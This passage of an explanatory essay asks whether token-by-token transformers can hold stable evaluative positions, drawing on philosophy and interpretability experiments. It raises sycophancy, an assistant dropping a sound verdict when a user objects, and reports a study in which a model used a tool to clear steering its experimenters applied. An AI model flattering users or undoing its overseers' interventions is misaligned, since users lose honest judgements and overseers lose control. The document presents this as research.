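# Can a transformer that writes one token at a time hold a stable evaluative position?

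## What the claim says and how a transformer writes text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Most of these networks use the transformer, a design from 2017. Because the text comes out piece by piece, many people conclude that nothing in the system weighs up what it writes, so it cannot hold a view. Others reply that how a system outputs words reveals little about what happens before each word.

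Suppose a user pastes in two cover letters for the same job and asks which is better. The first opens with a result, a one-third cut in invoicing errors. The second opens with the applicant's passion for the company. The assistant answers that the first is stronger because it gives evidence. The user replies, "I don't agree, I think the second one is better." The assistant may repeat its verdict with reasons, or it may apologise and praise the second letter. Did it have a view to begin with, and if so, did it keep that view after the objection?

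### How one token gets onto the page

Software first cuts the whole conversation into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. At the start, the vector for "passion" carries information only about that token and its place in the sequence, not about the tokens around it.

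The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first lets every position draw information from itself and earlier positions, with weights that the network computes anew for each text. This is how the vector at the word "second" can take in information from the paragraph about passion. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (Software stores some results from earlier positions in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.) By the last layer, the vector at the final position can reflect anything in the conversation.

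Suppose the reply so far reads "The stronger letter is the". The network multiplies the final vector h by a learned matrix and gets one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W·h + b

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a number the operator sets. If only "first" and "second" score high enough to matter, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5.

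The network has so far produced only probabilities, and a decoding method has to pick a token from them. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the reply contains "first" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 draws at random and picks "second" about a quarter of the time. The software adds the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, until the network produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. This loop is called autoregressive decoding, and each run of the network is called a forward pass. Robin Sloan's *Winter Garden* writes out the loop in about a dozen lines of code and points out that all of them are a normal computer program except the one that calls the forward pass.

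### Where the scores come from

The weights of the network come from training, which has two main phases. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to each next token. The training software then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the sum over positions of

−log p(correct token | all earlier tokens)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the network learns to give "way" a higher probability. During this training phase, the network always sees the true earlier text, even where it would have predicted something else. This practice is called teacher forcing.

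A base model, a network that has only been pretrained, makes a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model, and it continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire (Piper 2026, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, The Argument). Piper grants that GPT-2 is weak even for a base model, but a stronger one might well respond to the two cover letters by writing a third.

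Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, and then often on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a misconception the common view that post-training is a thin filter over a neutral core.

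The phrase "next-token predictor" can therefore refer to the architecture, which determines what a single forward pass can compute and which earlier results a later position can read; the training objective, which determines what the developers rewarded; or the decoding method, which turns probabilities into text. People who say that a model "just predicts the next token" often use a fact about one of these to draw a conclusion about another. For instance, if the assistant prefers the second letter on one run in four, the temperature setting may be the cause. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) warns against conflating teacher-forced training with autoregressive generation. Its tests covered both a transformer and Mamba, which is not a transformer, and a flaw that appears in both is hard to attribute to the transformer architecture.

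### What those who make the claim argue

The popular version of the claim is that language models produce text without thinking. Tyler Austin Harper, whose 2025 article in *The Atlantic* is the target of Piper's column, wrote that they do so by "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The slogans "glorified autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" express a similar view. Academic versions are more careful. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, because meaning needs intentions of a kind that a language model cannot plausibly have.

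Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, sets out an argument with numbered premises. His conclusion concerns moral responsibility, but he reaches it by way of the claim at issue here. As Keshet (2026) presents it in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, it runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". People blame someone who lies on purpose, since the lie expresses a commitment, and they do not blame someone who does harm during an epileptic seizure.
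2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and a capacity for self-attributed action. Intentionality is the philosopher's word for aboutness. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about the dog, and it means something to the person who has it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it so. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned; it has not made a mistake. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own and answering for it.
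3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility. Unpredictability has nothing to do with it.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attributed action.
5. So they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

The fourth premise matters most for the cover letters. Keshet defends it by arguing that the network computes a distribution and the software samples from it, so different answers on different runs reflect a random draw, not a system that deliberates, evaluates alternatives or commits to one of them. He also argues that the training objective encodes statistical regularities of language but no conditions for truth. Finally, he draws on John Searle's older argument that shuffling symbols by rule is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's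 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own.

He is right that sampling is not choosing. If the assistant says "second" because a random number landed in the top quarter of its range, nobody should call that a change of mind. But the random draw happens after the network has computed the scores. If the logits were 8 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, the draw would hardly ever matter, and greedy decoding removes it altogether. The remaining question is whether the network compared the letters when it computed the scores, and the draw doesn't affect the answer.

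In RLHF, the model generates answers during training, and the reward model scores each one as a whole. Keshet's account also omits this. He writes that training involves no sampling or generation by the model, which is true only of pretraining.

He applies the same argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He argues that the same mechanism produces these steps, and that when a system selects among several candidate solutions, it does so by likelihood, agreement among the candidates, or an external score. In his view, a model that writes five explanations and keeps the most common one has not endorsed it as its own conclusion. This seems a fair description of the methods he cites, which are prompting and search techniques from 2022 and 2023. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to produce useful reasoning. Experiments are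 needed to find out whether that training yields something closer to weighing reasons, since calling the process "statistical selection" does not settle the question.

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London is probably the author people cite most often for the claim, but his work does not straightforwardly support it. *Talking about Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2024) separates the "bare-bones" model, which only maps text to probabilities, from the larger system around it. Shanahan wrote that the bare model "is not in the business of making judgements". Someone who asks it who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing.

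He also doesn't think that fine-tuning changes much. He imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump. A base model might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a…" with flattery or an insult. After RLHF with raters who favour neutrality, it says "a well-known politician". On his account, the only change is that the model is now being asked which likely words raters would approve of.

Shanahan's redescription doesn't settle whether the assistant can hold a stable position on the cover letters. Raters presumably approve of sound verdicts, so predicting their approval well may require a network to identify the better letter. But raters may also approve of being agreed with, in which case the same training would teach the assistant to abandon its verdict when a user disagrees.

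Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects outright the reductionist reading of his earlier paper. When he says that language models "do not literally have beliefs", he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them. He makes no claim about their ultimate nature, so he should not be quoted as saying that they cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word fits better as a system gains vision, tools and a body.

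Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) make the strictest version of the claim that a transformer cannot hold a stable position, in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*. They asked ChatGPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors, choose silently, and say when it had chosen. It said that it had. When they restarted the conversation from that point several times, it named different choices, so no choice had existed.

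Their explanation takes two lines. The internal state of a transformer is a fixed function of the text so far:

State(t) = f(X(1), …, X(t))

Once someone knows the text, then, knowing the state as well tells them nothing more about the next output Y(t). In the notation of information theory:

I(State(t); Y(t) | X(1), …, X(t)) = 0

Training adds to the problem because the network learns to match everyone who might have continued this conversation, and some of them would pick rock, some paper and some scissors. Jahrens and Martinetz conclude that the model cannot make decisions in "feature space", meaning its internal vectors.

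Jahrens and Martinetz's mathematics is sound, but their conclusion depends on defining a thought as hidden information that influences the output and that the visible input does not determine. They acknowledge that this definition excludes reflexes, personal bias and character traits. It also excludes a verdict on two letters, because the letters differ and their text is in the input, whereas rock, paper and scissors are equally good and the pick has to be arbitrary. Jahrens and Martinetz allow for this case when they write that no decision can form *unless* the input conditions the model towards one. A deterministic chess program would fail their test too, even though it scores every position it considers. If anything, determinism suits a stable position, since the same letters ought to get the same verdict. They also concede that a hidden written chain of thought solves the rock-paper-scissors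 problem, because the pick then exists as text. Their argument is still useful as a warning about a model that claims to be keeping a secret choice in mind.

### A training task and what the network learned from it

The most common reply is that "next-token predictor" describes the task a network was trained on, not what it learned in order to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the point with evolution. Natural selection built human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing long division is not thinking about either. The post also describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks, a literal case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents the character count as a helix in a six-dimensional space and rotates such curves to compare quantities, which nobody would have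 guessed from the training task alone.

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein offer an example closer to judgement. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activations, and the probes erred on only 1.7% of squares. Tracking the board helps predict the next move, so training favoured a network that tracked it. Goldstein and Levinstein also report later researchers' suggestion that the network works out its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a neat algorithm. Even if it does, the board state can still be read from its activations.

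Millière and Buckner, also philosophers, think the opposing argument commits what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is inferring that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. Anyone who argues that a transformer cannot evaluate because it only predicts tokens needs evidence that a token predictor cannot implement evaluation.

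Another reply appeals to what developers trained the system to do after pretraining. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare chat assistants to Play-Doh, which began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. Post-training similarly optimises assistants for answering questions and giving advice. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer, however many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. Grzankowski et al. add that a determined reductionist could go further and call the model a mere number cruncher. Hardly anyone does, because the training objective justifies a higher-level description, and later objectives justify a higher one still. This reply establishes what an assistant is for, but not whether it does that well or makes any judgements in doing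 it.

So the reply shows only that an incapacity can't be inferred from the training task. It is not evidence that the assistant compared the two letters. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They see instability as the most serious threat, because a slight change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour.

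### The part of Keshet's case that no experiment reaches

Experiments can test Keshet's claims that transformers do not evaluate reasons, and that a model may assert that one ought to keep promises, later justify breaking them, and have no capacity to reconcile the two. But suppose researchers found a state inside the network that tracked the quality of cover letters, drove the verdict, survived pressure and changed when someone gave a good reason. Keshet could accept all of this and still ask whether the system had intrinsic intentionality, that is, whether the state meant anything *to the system*.

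Functionalists answer that there is nothing further to find. In their view, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a state that plays the role of a judgement is a judgement, whether it occurs in neurons or silicon. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states are meaningful for it. A functionalist can fairly object that the theory concerns internal causal organisation as well as outward behaviour, and that researchers can examine the inside of a transformer. The functionalist can also argue that being "meaningful for the system" must make some difference to what the system does, which experiments could look for, or else no evidence could count for or against it in a machine or a person.

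Some functionalists and their allies explain meaning with teleosemantic theories, on which a state is about whatever evolution selected it to track. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because toads with that state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a relevantly similar way. If so, what a model's states are about depends on the model's own history and does not have to come from a user's interpretation. Keshet would presumably reply that a history of selection still does not give the system a standpoint of its own. This is an old disagreement about minds in general, and readers can judge the rest of the claim without resolving it.

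### Four parts that experiments can test

That calls for definitions both sides could apply. In this report, an *evaluative position* is an internal state that ranks options or claims as better or worse, right or wrong, true or false, and that shapes later output. The position is *stable* if it doesn't change under rewording, resampling, further text or social pressure when nobody has given a new reason. Even a spam filter's internal score arguably meets the first definition. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether a model's positions can meet the second, and on how wide a range of subjects.

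In the example, "the advert asks for a warm, personal tone" is a reason, so an assistant can reasonably switch to the second letter on hearing it. "I don't agree" is barely a reason. It might justify a little less confidence, since the user may know the employer, but not a reversal.

With these terms the claim breaks into four parts, and each could be true while the others are false.

The first, about memory, is that only the text carries over from one token to the next. If this is true, changing the vectors stored at earlier positions while leaving every word in place should not affect what the model writes next. If it is false, such a change will alter the continuation, and researchers may be able to find a verdict on the letters before the word "first" appears. Jahrens and Martinetz showed that the state contains no information beyond what the text determines, but this does not settle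 the question, because later tokens may still depend on computation that the network did earlier.

Next comes the objective. A network that learned to score single tokens, the thought goes, has no way to judge an entire answer. In one sense it plainly has a score for entire answers, because the token probabilities multiply:

p(answer | prompt) = Π p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes writing token by token as statistically equivalent to generating the whole document. What the score measures is still an open question. If this part of the claim is true, the score should depend on fluency and familiarity, not on whether the answer is right, and training on judgements of full answers should change little beyond style. If it is false, scores for full answers should agree with an independent standard of quality, and the opening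 words of a reply should already suit a conclusion several paragraphs later.

The third part of the claim is that the model never evaluates what it has produced. The test is whether the model has a *self-evaluation loop*, in which it assesses its own output and the assessment changes what it produces next. Without such a loop, a mistake in the middle of an answer should not change the model's confidence or its next steps. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reported roughly this result in an experiment on small open models, whose stated confidence dropped by about one percentage point at most where the reasoning went wrong. With a loop, the model should catch some of its errors unprompted, and blocking the internal assessment should stop the corrections. Blocking the assessment is a necessary check because a phrase like "wait, let me check"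 can be a habit of style with no checking behind it.

Finally, the model's positions may merely follow the prompt. If so, its verdict on the letters should shift with the phrasing of the question, the order of the letters and the user's apparent wishes, and someone who knew only those things could predict it fairly well. Otherwise, the model should favor the same letter when those things change, and its verdict should shift when the letters themselves change. Consistency alone is weak evidence of a position, because an assistant that always prefers whichever letter comes first gives a repeatable answer without having any view of the letters. A tester therefore has to swap their order. An assistant could also have a stable goal of pleasing the user, which would make its verdicts vary widely with what each user seems to want.

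A single clear counterexample in any transformer, even a toy one, would refute the claim that a transformer cannot do this. To show that a particular assistant does not do it, one needs evidence about that assistant, with its own post-training, system prompt and decoding settings. Lin asks evaluators to report such settings and to test whether a result survives small changes to them, which many confident statements on both sides would fail to do. Behaviour on its own is ambiguous, since a firm answer can come from a judgement about the letters or from a trained habit of sounding firm. Interventions provide better evidence, because if researchers can change a state inside the network and the verdict changes with it in the predicted direction, they have reason to think that the state produced the ranking.

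## Checking what carries over from one token to the next

In a transformer, later positions can use many of the results that the network computed at earlier ones, though not in every layer. The assistant therefore doesn't have to compare the two cover letters from scratch before every word of its reply, as it would if only the text carried over between tokens.

### Which earlier results a new token can use

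In each layer, attention at the current position draws on what the layer below produced at earlier positions. The third layer, for example, can use second-layer results from anywhere earlier in the conversation. These results are stored as keys and values, the two sets of vectors in the KV cache. Attention compares the current position with each key to calculate a weight for that earlier position, then adds up the values using those weights.

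In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes this as a computer program with a row of memory blocks, one for each layer (around 10 in a small transformer, 100 or more in a very large one). For every token, the program goes through the blocks in order, writing to and reading from each exactly once. Later blocks hold results that took more computation to produce, but less of the program remains to process those results further.

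This example uses a network with only four layers, working on the cover letters. Each column is a position in the conversation, and the first layer is at the bottom.

| Layer | End of first letter | End of second letter | "better" (user's question) | "the" (reply) | "first" (reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | – | opening word of the reply | high score for "first" | next word of the reply |
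| 3 | – | – | verdict: first letter is stronger | – | – |
| 2 | summary: offers a result | summary: offers enthusiasm | user wants a comparison | – | – |
| 1 | phrase about invoicing | phrase about the company | the word in its phrase | the word in its phrase | the verdict, as a word |

The grid illustrates what the architecture allows, but a real network would spread the work over many more layers. By the end of each letter, the second layer has summarized it. At "better", the third layer uses both summaries to form the verdict. The fourth layer can use that verdict at every later position, so at "the" it raises the score of "first" without comparing the letters again.

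Information in the grid moves forward and upward, and it returns to lower layers only as a written token, so the lower three layers at "the" cannot use the verdict. The third layer could compare the letters again, since it can still read both summaries, but the first two layers have no information about the verdict until the network writes "first". That token enters at the bottom of its own column, where every layer can use it. Written reasoning brings late results back to the early layers in the same way.

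Developers accept this restriction because it makes training fast. During training the whole text already exists, so the software can run the first layer at every position at once, then the second, and so on. If the first layer at "the" needed the fourth layer's result from "better", the software would have to finish each token before starting the next. In nostalgebraist's view, parallel training probably accounts for most of the advantage transformers have over recurrent networks, the older design that passes a running state from each word to the next.

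The cost appears when a state has to change many times. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write such a process as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where s is the current state, x is the new input and f is the rule for updating. Each state depends on the one before, so in a transformer it generally has to form at least one layer higher, and after enough updates no layers remain.

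Mozer and colleagues give the example of a conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash about Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model took this to be a river bank when asked about footwear, but when asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it answered that he very probably would. Mozer and colleagues explain the mistake with experiments by Lepori and colleagues on another model, Gemma 2 9B. In that model's shallow layers, the vector for "bank" mixed the two meanings, and only the deep layers represented it clearly as a river bank. The shallow layers had no access to that result at later words, so they could fall back on the usual association between banks and ATMs. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but the architecture that allows it is the same.

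This is a slight limitation for the cover letters, because they stay the same and one comparison is enough. A long argument is harder when every reply shifts the balance a little. The network may still not need a layer for every reply, because it can sometimes combine steps. Someone adding twenty numbers can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds. Similarly, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for certain kinds of state tracking, the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. Mozer and colleagues point out that the proof shows suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

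Some newer designs pass results from late layers back to early ones without writing a token. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which gives a verdict more steps to form and take effect. But the repeated passes act as extra layers, and each new state must still be computed at a higher layer than the last, so looping extends the depth limit without removing it. Latent-reasoning models instead feed a vector from the end of the network back into the bottom in place of a token, and may do so several times before the next word. That vector could carry the verdict to the early layers along with its grounds and some degree of confidence, much more than the written word "first" carries. Some latent-reasoning models can track a changing state and others cannot. A fully recurrent transformer, in which deep layers at each position feed shallow layers at the next, removes the depth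 limit but gives up parallel training.

An ordinary transformer has none of these loops. That difference matters if holding a view requires a state that the whole network can keep revising. An evaluative position, as defined earlier, doesn't require such a state. A verdict in the third layer that drives the fourth layer at later positions already ranks the options and shapes the output.

### Nothing new in the cache, but work already done

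Arguments about memory often confuse two meanings of "state". It can mean information that the text does not contain, such as a secret choice of rock, paper or scissors. It can also mean work already done, which later steps use instead of repeating. A spreadsheet total is state only in the second sense. The column of figures determines the total, so it adds no information, but other formulas use it instead of adding up the column again. If someone types over the total, those formulas will give wrong answers even though the figures have not changed.

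The KV cache is like that total. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, showed that the software can throw the cache away and rebuild it exactly. A key and a value are fixed functions of the residual-stream vector h at the same position and layer:

K = R·norm(h)·W_K

V = norm(h)·W_V

Here norm rescales the vector, the W matrices are learned weights that stay fixed after training, and R is a rotation that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The tokens and the weights determine the residual vectors, and therefore the whole cache.

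Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens under greedy decoding with the usual cache, then 30 without it, where the software ran the entire text through the network again at every step. All 30 tokens matched in all six models. Working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

The reconstruction was exact except in Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The rebuilt keys in those layers were wrong because the method counted positions from the start of the text instead of the start of the window. This indexing error doesn't suggest that the cache holds hidden information. Gemma also produced the same 30 tokens when it reprocessed the whole text from scratch.

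Rounding can make cached and uncached runs produce different text. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the two kinds of run add numbers in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods on maths problems with three models. With 16-bit numbers, the texts diverged at some point in all 31,500 pairs of runs, but with 32-bit numbers, no token changed in any of the 600 problems they gave each model.

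The 16-bit figure is hard to interpret, because the average gap between the two runs' probabilities is about a hundred times larger in one set of results than in another. The 32-bit result is clearer and indicates that the cache differs from recomputation only through rounding.

Even a difference this small can matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) used 59 maths prompts on which a small model, TinyLlama, wrote different text in two 16-bit formats. For a single step, the experimenters ran the model in one format with the cache from the other, which changed the stored numbers but not the preceding text. On 47.5% of the prompts, the model then chose the token that the other run had chosen.

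Qasim and colleagues ran a small model on a question about which language people speak in France. At one layer, they replaced its vectors with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as for the Australian question, whichever of the 30 layers they chose. This had to happen, since they had replaced everything that the remaining layers use. But it shows that those layers use the computed vectors, not the original words.

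So Jahrens and Martinetz are right about information, but the stored results may still influence a choice. Testing this requires changing the stored results while keeping the words the same.

### Changing the cache and leaving the words alone

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did this with valence, meaning how good or bad a state is. To find a direction in each model's internal vectors that corresponds to valence, they first ran the model on short first-person passages, some about contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and others about distress, frustration, weariness and dread. They then subtracted the average vector for the bad states from the average for the good ones, after removing the main patterns that also appeared in neutral passages.

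1. The model received two meaningless labels, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0. Over 12 turns it wrote six short descriptions of each, with no interference.
2. The experimenters took the finished transcript and ran it through the model again from the beginning to build a new cache. During the turns about one randomly chosen zone, they added the valence vector at the middle layer, with a dose d between −1 and +1. They added nothing during the turns about the other zone.
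3. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The order of the two names in this question was random.
4. They repeated the process with other doses and with none. The visible text was identical every time.

Their measure was the choice margin, where S is the steered zone and U is the unsteered one:

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

They subtracted the margin for the same transcript without steering, so that a zone which happened to have a nicer description could not distort the result:

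Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering, so the odds favoring Zone W6 rose from about 6:1 to about 34:1. The model named Zone W6 both times, so its answer alone didn't show the change.

Across 160 sessions with this model, the margin rose steadily with the dose, and negative doses lowered it. Twenty-four random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, centred near zero, so the result does not come from disturbance in general. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects than the valence direction in the models that showed a clear result.

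Berg and Kaiser tested several other explanations. The effect reversed when they asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If steering only made the label more prominent, the model would be more likely to name it in answer to any question. Most models could also reproduce a passage about as accurately as before, which suggests that steering did not scramble the record of what the descriptions contained. Positive steering still favoured the steered zone even when they removed the descriptions and left only the zone's name with an empty reply.

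The effect was robust in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B), but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. When the experimenters combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, valence had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven models. However, in Qwen3-32B the whole effect came from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the largest doses. The five robust results are enough to refute the claim that a transformer carries over nothing but text. The two weaker results are a reason not to assume that every assistant uses stored valence in the same way.

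OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from successive stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could look for when the effect appears. It was nearly absent in the base model and still small after training on example answers. It grew mainly during preference training with DPO, and the final round of reinforcement learning slightly reduced it. The valence direction hardly changed during these stages, so DPO seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

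The base model may carry state forward without using it to choose, since even openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions of the zones had little effect on its choice. DPO appears to have strengthened the tendency to choose what is good, whether the evidence for it is in the words or only in the cache.

In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could turn its own steering on or off. The experimenters told it that they were applying an "adjustment", without saying what this did, and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. The model cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength on about 21%. It cleared positive steering on only 4–5% of turns and random directions on about 7%. It cleared the steering even while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. It did not use the apply tool significantly more often under positive steering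 than under no steering.

These removal rates are weaker evidence about hidden state than the zone choices are. Steering was active while the model wrote, so it affected the visible text too, and the model may have reacted to its own gloomy sentences. The experimenters acknowledge this. They also tested only one model.

Berg and Kaiser tested the obvious explanation for the zone experiment, that the model remembers having had a bad time in one of the zones. They rewrote the transcripts so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steered only the passages about her visits. The model's own choice moved about as much as before. The effect of Maya's visits divided by the effect of the model's own visits was 1.08 in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B.

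The experimenters then put both visitors into one conversation and also asked which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering moved the predictions about Sam at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. In these mixed conversations, the model's own visits did count for somewhat more in its own choice. On the whole, though, the stored value seems to attach to the zone, the way a star rating attaches to a restaurant and influences people who have never eaten there. This is the more useful kind of state for the cover letters, since a verdict is supposed to be about the letters rather than how it felt to read them.

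These results show that hidden state can influence a choice, but not that ordinary text leaves such a state behind. The same model given the same text builds the same cache, apart from rounding, so in ordinary use two identical conversations never carry different valence. Berg and Kaiser had to create the difference artificially to separate the influence of the cache from that of the words.

Their full dose was also large, between 15% and 70% of the typical size of the model's own vectors, depending on the model. They still detected the effect at one thirty-second of that dose in the three models they checked, which makes it less likely that the effect requires an extreme disturbance. But the options were meaningless labels, and a good-or-bad signal may matter more when nothing else distinguishes the options than when a model compares two cover letters, which differ in many other ways.

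### Whether emotions persist or return when needed

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about ordinary text in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its activations on the stories to find a vector for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly each emotion was present at every token of an unrelated text, without steering the model.

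In one test, a user writes that their marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the early layers, the difference between the versions largely disappeared once the wording became identical. The late layers carried it through the description of the party, though only weakly for much of it. It became large again at the colon just before the assistant's reply, where the model has to produce either congratulations or something more careful. So ordinary text leaves a state that affects how the network processes later, identical words.

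However, this state changes with the text rather than persisting like a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. If a text says that one person is calm and another is afraid, and later refers back to the calm one, the calm vector at that reference is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones. The fear vector stays low. The network apparently retrieves the emotion when the person is mentioned again, rather than keeping it active in between.

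They also searched directly for a state that stays active throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker showed an emotion, hid it, or felt it while discussing something unrelated. The classifier identified the correct emotion in 39% to 83% of new examples, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 15 emotions.

That looked promising, but when Sofroniew and colleagues ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. This suggests that it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, it is probably either in a form their linear methods could not find or implicit in the keys and values, where attention can recall it when needed.

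Scott Sauers and colleagues (2026), whose work Berg and Kaiser summarise, found that a short burst of steering can leave emotion-related traces that are detectable hundreds of tokens later. The emotion need not stay active throughout to leave these traces, because the keys and values from the steered passage remain in the cache and later positions can draw on them repeatedly. Researchers could test this by replacing the steered passage's keys and values with unsteered ones partway through the text. The trace would survive if later positions had copied the emotion forward, but fade if they were retrieving it from the steered passage each time.

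*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) modestly supports retrieval. In 200 generated replies to emotional messages, the emotion words in the user's message received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words. The model was still drawing on those words as it wrote, although attention weights alone do not show how the words affected the reply. The match between the reply's internal representation and the target emotion generally weakened towards the end of the reply.

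The reply's representation matched the target emotion in 85% of cases for "grateful" and in none for "devastated". A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model no longer represented the emotion, since a good reply to a devastated person should not itself sound devastated.

The best current answer is that the stored results persist, while the emotion becomes active mostly where it is relevant to the text. People's opinions are similar in at least this respect, since someone can have a settled view of a colleague without thinking about the colleague all day. A stable position therefore requires the network to retrieve the same verdict whenever the question comes up, even if no signal stays active at every token.

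If the verdict on the cover letters works this way, the user's "I don't agree" cannot erase it. Attention runs only backwards, so later text cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions. The objection adds new entries to the cache, and the network uses both old and new entries to generate each token of the reply. If the assistant then apologises and praises the second letter, its cache still contains everything that led it to prefer the first, unless the software has discarded old entries to save memory.

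## Checking whether next-token prediction can judge a whole answer

A network that pretraining scores only on the next token may still be able to weigh a complete answer, though many people infer that it can't. A chess player makes one move at a time, but whether a move is good depends on positions several moves away. Similarly, whether "first" is a good next word in a reply about the two cover letters depends on what the assistant could go on to write.

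### How a token's score can contain the value of what follows

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, make this exact by comparing two ways of assigning probabilities to answers. An autoregressive model scores each possible next token. An energy-based model gives each complete answer a single score R, and higher-scoring answers are more probable:

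p(answer) = exp(R(answer)) / Σ exp(R(any possible answer))

An energy-based model scores whole answers, but generating text with it is hard because turning those scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. Blondel and colleagues proved that every energy-based model has an autoregressive counterpart that gives each answer the same probability, and that every autoregressive model has such an energy-based counterpart.

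The conversion works backwards from the end of the answer. Let r be the reward that a token earns immediately, and V the value of everything that could come after it. The token's score q is then

q(context, token) = r(context, token) + V(context + token)

V(context) = log Σ exp(q(context, next token))

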